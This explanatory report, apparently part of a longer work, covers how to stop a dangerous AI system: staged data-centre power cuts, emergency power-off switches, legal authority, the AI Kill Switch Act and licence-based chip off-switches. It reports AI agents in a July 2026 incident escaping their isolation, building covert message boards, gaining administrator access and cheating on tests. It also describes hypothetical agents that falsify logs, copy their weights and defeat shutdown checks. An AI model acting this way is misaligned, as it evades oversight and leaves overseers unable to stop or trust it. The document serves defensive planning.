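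Staff can first cut off the particular computers and connections that make the AI dangerous, because the grid responds only to the change in electrical load. At the earlier rate of about 1,000 chips per megawatt, a suspect model running on 5,000 chips uses only about 5 MW, and cutting that off at once would hardly affect the grid. If staff do not know which machines are involved, they could cut the site's outside network links immediately and then reduce its power in stages. The system could still damage data inside the building, so staff should switch off the machines with the most sensitive access next.

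A data centre can stop its servers without cutting all of its power demand. Ghosh and Sadi estimate that computers and network equipment use 40 to 50% of a data centre's power and cooling another 30 to 40%. If the cooling stays on while the servers stop, the grid loses roughly half as much load as it would if the whole site switched off, and the hardware is less likely to overheat.

A site could also stop its computers at once if other equipment briefly drew power in their place. Ghosh and Sadi propose large resistors at the substation, which turn electricity into heat while the generators adjust. They simulated a site that suddenly dropped 500 MW of computing load. Without a resistor, a generator's output swung to 1.6 times its rating, which might have made it disconnect. A 250 MW resistor reduced the swing. Disconnecting the resistor causes a second, smaller disturbance, so on a grid with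 a lot of solar and wind power they used three resistors and removed them one at a time, all within about a second. No one has yet tested the design on a real data centre, and resistors that run for a second would reduce the initial disturbance but could not support a shutdown lasting several minutes. Batteries that charge as the servers stop might cover a longer period.

The site's owner and the grid operator would need to agree on the details before an emergency:

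- who may order the shutdown, and how the grid operator can check that the order is genuine
- how many megawatts each stage removes, and in what order
- when the danger from the AI justifies dropping everything at once, despite the risk of a blackout
- who decides when the site may reconnect

They also need a way to communicate that does not depend on the public telephone network, which intruders flooded in Ukraine. The grid operator should not have a veto over the shutdown, or an attacker could block it by cutting their communications. A workable rule might be that the site warns the operator if it can, then begins the agreed stages of shutdown even if it gets no answer.

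Staging also limits the harm from a false order. An attacker who could send a valid-looking stop command to dozens of AI sites could use the AI emergency system to attack the grid. Limiting how much load each site drops per minute would give operators time to notice and compensate. The limit must apply only to the electrical load, because slowing the isolation of suspect machines would protect the AI as well.

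### Keeping the grid running and bringing it back

Manual operation ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine within hours, but it requires local switches and enough trained people to visit each substation. Many substations, including those at the Polish wind and solar farms, normally have no staff. A company that replaces its technicians with remote control saves money but loses its best-proven way to recover from an attack. Regular drills would show whether the remaining staff could reach all the important sites before the batteries there ran down.

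Protective relays, like safety controllers, are harder to defeat if they have a backup device of a different design that staff can reprogram only on site. Some relays cannot be completely isolated, because they have to compare measurements from both ends of a long line to locate a fault. PNNL (2020), a study from a US national laboratory, examined ways to make relays that depend on such communications less exposed. Simple measures also matter, and *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that US agencies responded to the Polish attacks by urging operators to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to enforce such changes.

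For data centres, the main remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires large customers to stay connected during brief disturbances that the grid has handled correctly. On November 16, 2026, PJM (2026) asked federal regulators to approve such a rule for computing sites of 50 MW or more from January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event. This is plausible because the fault was brief and the relays had cleared it.

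National standards are following more slowly. NERC's first rules for large computing sites passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). According to PJM, the first national rules will not cover ride-through, which should follow in 2027. The rules also exclude sites below the 50 MW threshold, although many small sites with the same settings could still disconnect together.

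Ride-through rules could conflict with an emergency AI shutdown because they require a site to stay connected even when someone may want it off. The rules therefore need an exception for deliberate shutdowns. That exception should require a separate order, so that a voltage dip alone can't trigger it.

A restart plan has to assume that the attackers are still in the network. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered quickly because it had backups of its controllers' programs that the intruders could not erase. Grid companies need offline copies of these programs, spare devices, and power for their radios and control rooms that no one can switch off remotely. They should test a line's relays before restoring power to it. Large AI sites should reconnect in small steps late in a black start, after hospitals, water pumps and reactor cooling systems, which cannot wait.

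## Whether an AI data centre can be stopped by cutting its power

Plans for stopping and restarting large AI sites assume that somebody can switch a site off in the first place. Many people take this for granted. Computers need electricity, they reason, so the owners or the government can always pull the plug. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody can find the hardware that the AI system is running on.
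2. Somebody has the authority to order a stop.
3. The people who receive the order carry it out.
4. The machines really lose their power.
5. The system does not start again somewhere else.

Cutting the power works only if all five conditions are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of success would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The real chances depend on the case. A company stopping its own experiment has a much easier task than a government trying to stop someone else's system.

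### Six responses, with the power cut last

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six levels. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect trouble | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
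| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
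| 5 | Compel network companies to cut the site off | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Commercial tools for the second rung already exist. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, which can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. It can block only credentials that someone has recorded. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case of an agent that falsifies its logs, the agent had made new credentials for itself and nobody had a complete list. The third rung also failed, because the developer had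 licensed the model to another firm and did not control the adapted version or the machines it ran on.

Failures of the first five rungs are not independent if the AI system is an adversary. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, and could also compromise the computers that would transmit the order. Several rungs might then fail for the same reason, just as one intruder can disable two redundant safety controllers. If each rung failed one time in five, all five could therefore fail together more often than once in 3,000 emergencies, the approximate rate if the failures were independent.

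### Finding the machines

A developer testing a model in its own data centre knows roughly where the model is running, but a government looking for somebody else's system may not. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it, because running a model takes much less computing than training it.

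*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing an AI system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. At best, this leads to a few data centres that are easy to find, but at worst, many copies are running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

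Even an address that leads to the right building does not show which racks to switch off. The operator also needs accurate records of which customer is using which machine, and an agent that has rented capacity under several names will appear in those records as several customers. At the earlier rate of about 1,000 chips per megawatt, an agent on 100 chips uses about 100 kilowatts. Switching off a whole 50-megawatt building to stop it would cut 500 times as much power as necessary and could shut down other tenants' systems, such as a hospital's records.

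Barnett and colleagues think governments could do much of the searching in advance. They see no technological hurdle to tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre, or to inspecting the sites where the chips end up. The technology for chips to securely report their own location is much less developed, and they give it their lowest readiness rating. They urge governments to start tracking soon because the task gets harder with every shipment.

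### Ordering the stop and carrying it out

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could today lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators quickly enough. They chose to consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

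The legal obstacles exist mostly because the rules are old and were written for other purposes. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the laws governing the grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, and that lawmakers did not foresee that computers in one building might endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the AI agent might copy itself elsewhere during the delay.

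US officials have some emergency powers over the electricity that data centres use, but the recent orders would not stop a computer. They aimed to relieve the grid while data centres kept working. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators so that residents had more grid power for air conditioning (Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October allowed a power distributor to do much the same with large customers if necessary to prevent blackouts (Combs (2026), *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

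AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they can reduce it or temporarily cut it off in an emergency. The aim is to keep homes supplied during events such as heatwaves. A city might also be able to use this power against a dangerous AI system more quickly than a court could act, but the site's backup generators would still start.

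Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power-shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They think that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and that a grid cut is "at best a weak backstop".

Voluntary action is much faster, since a data centre operator does not need a judge's permission to cut its own power. But it may need to check that its contracts allow this, because other tenants could sue, and stopping a popular model costs money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue. It says that AI companies found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw a model planning to steal its own weights (the files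 that hold what it has learned).

OpenAI's behaviour since July 2026 is partial evidence against this. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. However, these pauses affected research on future models, and taking a product away from paying customers would be a harder test.

### Following the electricity

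Power reaches the servers through a series of switches and energy stores. If somebody has found the site and the operator is willing to help, the effect of a manual stop depends on where along this path it acts.

| Part of the path | What it does | What a manual stop there achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Brings high-voltage power to the site | The site loses mains power, and its backups take over |
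| Switchgear and transformers | Divide the power between buildings and lower its voltage | One building or the whole site loses mains power, and its backups take over |
| Standby generators | Replace the mains during a long outage | Nothing while the mains is on; during an outage, the servers run until the batteries are empty |
| Battery backup | Bridges the gap until the generators start | Opening its output stops everything it supplies almost at once |
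| Room and rack distribution | Carries power to each row of servers | A row or a rack stops almost at once |
| Server | Converts the power for its chips | One machine stops |

A shutdown has to cut the power between the last large energy store, usually the batteries, and the servers. If the utility disconnects the site from the grid, backup systems designed to keep the servers running respond. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* reports that storage inside the server cabinets responds within milliseconds and the battery backup in less than a second, and slower systems then take over. The cabinet storage makes little difference to a manual stop because it is too small to keep a server running for long.

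Backup generators can power a data centre for days. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites the state's environmental regulator as saying that the data centres served by the substation ran on backup power for several days. An AI agent whose data centre lost grid power would have days to look for other computers to run on, unless someone shut down the generators or stopped their fuel deliveries.

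Some data centres have no grid connection to cut. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with a planned capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Many of these may be late or never open. At a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours and the site ran on diesel generators. To stop it during that outage, a government would have had to stop two sets of engines or get somebody inside to open the switches near the servers.

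Opening those switches can be slow, because operators build data centres so that no single fault cuts off a server. Each server commonly has two power supplies on separate feeds, and either feed can keep it running. A shutdown therefore has to cut both feeds, as in a 2-of-2 vote, and one stuck switch is enough to block it.

Suppose a site has 100 rows of servers with two feeds each, and each switch has the 0.0044 chance of failing on demand calculated earlier for a single channel. The probability that all 200 switches open is (1 − 0.0044)²⁰⁰, or about 41%, which leaves a 59% chance that at least one row keeps running. Staff can get around a stuck switch by opening another one further up the path, but only if they check every row and find it. Many battery systems also have a bypass that supplies the servers directly from the mains during maintenance, and somebody has to open that too.

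### The red button

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the door. It cuts power to all the equipment in the room, including power from the batteries, and often stops the ventilation too. The button is there for fires and electric shocks. Firefighters need to know that nothing in the room is live before they spray water, and a technician who sees a colleague getting a shock has no time to look for the right breaker.

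The emergency power-off button is the most useful switch on the site for stopping an AI system because it cuts power between the backup batteries and the computers, so the batteries can't keep them running. But each button covers only one room or hall. At a large site, staff may have to press every button or find a switch that covers a whole building.

Operators worry much more about somebody pressing the button by mistake. A visitor can take it for a door release, and a contractor can hit it with a ladder. Servers that stop without warning may lose data, and a bad restart can do more damage than the stop. In May 2017, a power failure at a British Airways data centre disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers. The airline's parent company said an engineer had disconnected the power supply, and that the serious damage came when the power returned in an uncontrolled way.

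Common precautions include a hinged cover, an alarm that sounds when somebody lifts it, a clear label, and a second button or key that staff must use at the same time. Each makes an accidental shutdown less likely but adds something that can go wrong in a real emergency, for example if the person with the key is away. Some owners have no button at all. The US electrical code allows simpler wiring in computer rooms with a single means of disconnecting the equipment, but owners can do without one if they follow the ordinary wiring rules.

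Whether the button works also depends on its wiring. In a common design, pressing it sends current to a coil that trips the breaker. If the wire to the coil has broken, the button does nothing and the room keeps running. In the opposite design, called de-energise-to-trip, a broken wire stops the equipment. Operators often prefer the first design because a loose connection cannot shut down a room of working servers. However, only a test will reveal a broken wire, and a full test means cutting the power. An operator can do most of the test safely by disconnecting the coil from the breaker and checking that the current arrives, then test the breaker itself when the room is already off for maintenance.

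### Weaknesses in the equipment

An intruder, or an AI system with access to the site's networks, might interfere with a shutdown through the equipment that manages the building, its backup power and its servers. Researchers have reported weaknesses in all three kinds of equipment.

Building management systems, like much operational technology, often lack authentication, and owners sometimes leave them reachable from the internet with the factory password. An intruder could stop the cooling to force servers to shut down, or show staff normal temperatures while a room overheats. Owners can put these systems on a separate network, require two-factor authentication for remote access, and keep thermometers and cooling controls that staff can use on site. A building management system should also have no control over the emergency power-off circuit.

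Battery backups increasingly have network connections so that staff can check their condition remotely. In 2022 researchers at the security company Armis described flaws in a widely used brand that could let an outsider take control of a unit, partly because it did not properly check who had written its software updates. The 2015 attackers in Ukraine used the ordinary remote controls to schedule a power cut, without needing such a flaw. An intruder could also make a unit ignore a remote order to switch off. Owners should take the units off the internet, change their passwords and install only updates that carry a valid digital signature. A hand-operated breaker on the output still works if an intruder controls the electronics.

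Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which technicians use to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. The controller stays on while the server is connected to power, even when the server itself is off, so an intruder with access to it could turn the server back on after staff had shut it down. Some published flaws let an attacker use the controller without a valid password, and CISA warned in 2025 that attackers were exploiting one of them. Operators need to keep these controllers on a separate network and update them promptly. To be sure a suspect server stays off, they should also disconnect its rack from the power, because a compromised controller might not carry out a shutdown order.

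### A copy somewhere else

Cutting the power doesn't erase a server's disks or affect a copy in another building. Colgan and colleagues say that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

The time a copy takes depends mainly on the size of the model's files and the speed of the connection. If the files total one terabyte (8 trillion bits), a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would send them in about 13 minutes. A court order would certainly come too late, and so might a responder who took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm.

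A limit on outgoing traffic would help more than a faster switch. If the machines that hold the model's files could send only 10 million bits a second to the outside world, the same copy would take more than nine days. The limit has to be set outside the machines it restricts, where an agent cannot change it, and the operator has to watch for someone moving the files in small pieces or by another route.

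To run a copy of a large model, the agent would also have to rent or hijack powerful chips with a lot of memory. Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud companies, online financial services and websites that hire remote workers check that their customers are real, identifiable people. These checks would slow down an agent with money and false papers, but one using stolen accounts might get past them.

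Barnett and colleagues call it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems that are contained to data centres, while Colgan and colleagues say that the authorities cannot count on a fast shutdown. These claims conflict much less if the first is read as a technical one. Barnett and colleagues leave open who gives the order and under which law, and Colgan and colleagues spend most of their paper on those questions. Neither group expects a power cut to stop a system that has already spread widely.

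How hard it is to shut down a data centre by cutting its power depends on whether the people with access to the building cooperate. If a utility opens a breaker outside the fence, backup power keeps the data centre running, but an electrician inside the building can shut off the backup in minutes.

The papers differ on how reliably the system could be found. Barnett and colleagues propose gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres and inspecting them regularly. Colgan and colleagues describe the United States today, where many smaller sites can run a model and nobody keeps a complete list. Governments would learn more from a drill than from either paper. Officials could pick a harmless test program in a commercial data centre, give the operator no warning, and time how long it took to find the program, get a lawful order and confirm that the right machines were off.

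### What happened in July 2026

The best-documented attempt to stop a misbehaving AI system did not involve cutting the power. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of it. OpenAI was testing several models on 898 tasks that required them to break into software. Its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere.

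The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But during training runs in May, agents found they could leave messages for each other in a store of software packages that many of them used. They also made the store fetch web pages for them. By early July their activity had overloaded the store. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the store by July 8, which also wiped the messages. The tests then resumed, and agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board the same day.

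This stop failed at its last step. The team had removed one method of communication without knowing how much the agents depended on it or that they could find another. In late May, a different internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why this mattered. The AI monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests.

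The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers from July 11. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after a security alert on July 19, eight days later and 68 days after the first message. Investigators connected the two events the next day. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible so that nobody would restart it.

Nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave the order. OpenAI owned the experiment, had the authority to stop it and knew which tests to stop. It was in a far better position than a government facing a hostile or careless operator, yet it took more than two months to realise it needed to act. The incident provides little evidence about whether a model would resist a shutdown, because most of the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many had already found the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grader would reject it.

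### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI described a new way to stop its research models. According to *Control Room*, a central system tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes how OpenAI stops a job by withdrawing its permission to use the model rather than by cutting power. When a monitoring model finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated. The 35-second delay occurs because the software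 saves time by consulting a temporary store of recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. Because of this disconnection by default, a fault or an attack could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. This is a reasonable trade-off for research, which can usually wait.

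OpenAI has also automated one decision to stop training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese-language report on the company's safety measures, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In July, a person had to notice and understand that this had happened.

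Thirty-five seconds is impressive for a system that covers a company's whole research infrastructure, but it doesn't include the time a person or an automated system takes to decide to stop the job. If OpenAI had had that system in July, it would have saved at most some minutes or hours out of 68 days, unless better monitoring had also led to an earlier decision. When a human responder takes the full 30 minutes to decide, the halt accounts for only about 2% of the total time.

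The halt also works only on OpenAI's own research systems, so it cannot stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers. It cannot undo what an agent has already done, and a program the agent left on another company's server can keep running without further output from the model. OpenAI's public products, including ChatGPT, use a different, more centralised arrangement, with their own procedures for taking a model offline.

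An agent might also attack the software that checks the permissions. In July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. With similar control over the machines that run the model, agents might be able to make the software skip the check, even if Control Room was working properly. OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when others fail. The most convincing evidence that it would withstand such an attack would be a test in which outsiders, or one of OpenAI's own models, started with administrator access and tried to keep a job running after the order to stop. An operator could still use the room's power switches as a second method, since they do not depend on any of this software.

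### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it on a system capable of causing catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to DW, the company would disable or slow the technical processes that the system depends on, rather than use a physical switch.

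Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the details:

- The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
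- Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.
- Fines could be as high as $2 million a day, rising to $20 million if a company disobeyed an emergency order.

The bill would strengthen the second premise of the pull-the-plug argument. It names an official who can order a stop and requires the company to prepare for one, so the order would not depend on electricity law or on a utility. It would also address a general complaint from Colgan and colleagues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. How much the bill helped would depend on the department's rules, such as whether companies had to prove in regular drills that their switches worked.

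Penalties of $20 million a day would put heavy pressure on a small company. A system earning the minimum $500 million a year would bring in about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty would be almost 15 times its revenue. But the penalties would total $7.3 billion a year. If a system earned more than that, its owner would lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay for ignoring it, though defying the government would have other consequences.

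The bill would not have covered the July incident that preceded it, which began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast, a reportable incident has to happen outside structured testing, and the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The revenue requirement may also exclude newly released systems, because they might have earned nothing in the previous year. People understand the behaviour of a developer's newest models least, so the bill would leave out some of the cases in which a switch is most likely to matter.

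Critics object to the idea of the switch as well as to the bill's drafting. The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), gives the strongest form of the objection. The engineering concern behind it is sound. If power grids and air traffic control come to rely on a few AI systems, a false order or a stolen password could shut down many services at once, which would make the switch a valuable target. The bill's supporters can reply that this target already exists, because companies have ways to take their models offline. A legal duty would at least let the department set security standards for these shutdown mechanisms.

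An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that a shutdown power can be abused for political or commercial reasons if too few people control it, but becomes useless when it matters if too many have to agree. The expert wants a clear record of why the authorities stopped a model. The bill favours speed, since one department gives the order and only has to consult the other officials. It could limit abuse without slowing the first response by making emergency orders lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms them.

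In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. On November 18, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, which will give him more say over the party's agenda from January. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

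## Stop orders, running licences and the keys behind them

The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official order a stop, but the order would still have to reach the machines. One way is to send a stop order, a message that must arrive for the system to stop. The other is to issue a running licence, a permission that expires, so the system runs only while somebody keeps renewing it.

An attacker can defeat a stop order by blocking it. Blocking messages doesn't defeat a running licence, because the machine stops when its current licence expires. To keep the machine running, the attacker has to forge a new licence or bypass the part of the machine that checks it. A running licence applies the de-energise-to-trip principle to messages, with a delay before the stop.

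| What an attacker does | A machine that waits for a stop order | A machine that needs a running licence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks all messages | Keeps running | Stops when its current licence expires |
| Forges a message or replays an old one | Stops needlessly | Keeps running without permission |
| Destroys every copy of the key that signs messages | Keeps running, and nobody can order it to stop | Stops, and nobody can restart it |

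In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) chose a licence for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. OpenAI's Control Room is also close to a running licence, because a research job can use a model only while its permission is valid.

A running licence stops a dangerous machine only if it isn't renewed. If a server renews every licence automatically, the machine will keep running while staff are distracted or undecided, just as it would if they had to issue a stop order. If a person has to approve each renewal, the machine will stop when that person is undecided, but it will also stop when they are on holiday.

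### How a machine recognises a genuine message

Both designs usually rely on digital signatures to tell genuine messages from forged ones. The signer has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and publishes a public key calculated from it. In ECDSA, a widely used signature method, the calculation is

Q = dG

where d is the private key, Q is the public key and G is a fixed point on a mathematical curve that everyone knows. A computer can work out Q from d in a fraction of a second, but working back from Q to d should take impossibly long. The signer uses d and the text of a message to calculate the signature. Anyone who has Q can then check that the signer knew d and that nobody has altered the message since.

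A signature does not show when a message was sent, so an attacker could record a valid licence and replay it every week. To prevent this, the chip in Petrie's design generates a new random number, called a nonce, for each licence. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that nonce alone. The chip rejects an old licence because it contains an old nonce.

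The nonces are 128 bits long, so repeats are very unlikely. Petrie imagines a million chips, each with 1,000 separate circuits that need two licences a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, but the difference has no practical effect.)

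A licence that expires on a set date also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Petrie avoids this problem by measuring computation instead of time. Each licence adds to an allowance, every operation uses up a little of it, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero. A licence can therefore last twice as long on a chip that runs at half speed. The authority must also limit how many licences it issues to each chip, or an owner could stockpile them.

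The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This makes a power cut a more effective way to stop an AI system, because the chips can't resume work without new licences. But after a blackout, every chip in the region would need a new licence at the same time, so the licensing service would have to restart before the data centres could.

### What a seven-day licence does

Suppose every chip needs a seven-day licence, which it renews on the day it expires, and renewals are spread evenly over the week. If the authority stops renewing licences, some chips stop within minutes and others run for almost seven more days, with an average of 3.5 days. The fraction still running after t days is 1 − t/7, so 86% are still running after one day.

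A large training run would be affected sooner, because it uses many chips at once. If it uses 1,000 chips with random renewal times, the first chip will stop after about ten minutes on average (seven days divided by 1,001). This might interrupt the run, but the operator, or an AI system in control of the machines, could continue on the remaining chips.

If the authority wants the chips to run but its licence server breaks down, a one-day outage stops about one chip in seven. An outage longer than seven days stops every chip, which for the owners is a spurious trip of their whole fleet.

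Chips can survive short outages if they renew their licences early. If a chip renews a licence of length L at intervals of r, and each new licence replaces the old one, it can run through any outage shorter than L − r. After renewals end, it runs for L − r/2 on average. With seven-day licences renewed daily, an outage of up to six days stops nothing, but a deliberate shutdown takes 6.5 days on average, instead of 3.5 if chips renewed only at expiry. No schedule can avoid this trade-off, because a chip that can't reach the server can't distinguish a server failure from the authority's refusal to renew.

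A one-hour licence makes the shutdown much faster than a seven-day one. Chips that renew on expiry run for 30 minutes on average after the authority stops renewing, and never for more than an hour. But any licence server outage longer than an hour also stops every chip, so an attacker who wants to shut down a country's data centres has to keep the server offline for only an hour instead of a week. The server also has to renew licences 168 times as often, which for a million chips means about 278 a second instead of fewer than two.

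Petrie prefers licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communications or deliver new licences by satellite or by hand on a storage device. A courier could keep a disconnected data centre running on seven-day licences but not on hourly ones.

Even an hour could be too long to stop an AI system from copying itself, since sending a one-terabyte model over a fast connection takes only about 13 minutes. The copy would still need chips to run on. If those chips also needed licences, the authority could refuse to renew the licences if it knew which chips the copy was using. Otherwise, it would have to stop many innocent users to be sure of stopping the copy.

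An authority could issue long licences in ordinary times and shorter ones when the danger grows. But the move to shorter licences would take effect slowly, because a chip that has just received a seven-day licence can use it for seven days whatever the authority decides later.

Combining the two designs might be better. The chips would shut down within seconds of receiving a signed stop order, and if an attacker blocked every message, their licences would still run out within a week. The combination would also have the weaknesses of both designs, because an attacker could cause an outage by forging a stop order or by cutting off renewals for a week.

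### Requiring several signatures

A single official with the private key could stop every chip by refusing to sign, or keep dangerous ones running by signing when others object. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

The arithmetic is the same as for voting arrangements in safety systems. If a licence needs three of five signatures, an attacker with three stolen keys can forge one, and any three signers can block one by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery harder but lets any one signer stop every chip by refusing.

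A signer who cannot be reached has the same effect as one who refuses to sign. If an attacker cuts the communications of three of the five signers, the chips stop when their licences expire, even though all five want them to keep running.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a group of states could share control over AI chips in this way. Rival governments might accept shared control more readily than control by a single country. But if everyone's approval were required, any government could shut down the others' computers by withholding its own. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has built a prototype of multi-party control over training runs, and that basic questions remain open, including what should happen when a signer does not respond.

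### Putting the licence check in the chip

Anyone who controls a computer can easily remove a licence check in ordinary software. Several proposals therefore put the check in the AI chip or next to it.

The idea of an operating licence for AI chips became well known through *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Each data-centre chip would contain a security module, a small protected circuit that stops the chip from working unless its firmware (built-in software) is up to date. The module could also require a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls by making smuggled chips stop working when their licences expired.

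Other proposals differ in what happens when the licence runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes *offline licensing*, which gives a chip a budget of calculations, after which it shuts down or slows severely. Ansari cites a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. This would ruin a large training run, but an owner with 100,000 such chips would still have the computing power of 1,000, which might be enough to run a dangerous model that already exists. A licence meant to stop an AI system therefore has to stop the chip completely.

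Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could check a licence and enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It could block the chip if the owner did not install a firmware update about every three months. The designs would be public so rival states could inspect them.

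A single guarantee processor also gives attackers a single target, so Petrie's later paper proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. Each block checks its own licence and controls a simple but necessary function, such as addition or the routing of data. Disabling a few blocks doesn't help an attacker who lacks a valid licence, because the others still make the chip's results wrong. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

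In the voting terms used earlier, this is a 1-of-10,000 arrangement. An attacker has to corrupt all 10,000 blocks to keep an unlicensed chip working properly. The drawback is that one faulty block is enough to spoil a licensed chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would fail because of a faulty block. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work and expects manufacturers to control the risk as they do for a chip's many other circuits.

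The 10,000 blocks also give much less protection if they are identical, since one design error could make all of them vulnerable. Petrie recommends putting several designs on each chip, each based on different security assumptions.

### What exists so far

No AI chip on sale is known to have the kind of off switch Petrie describes, but manufacturers sell many of the parts for one, as the table shows.

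| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Checks that firmware carries a valid signature | In commercial use, including on Nvidia's H100 |
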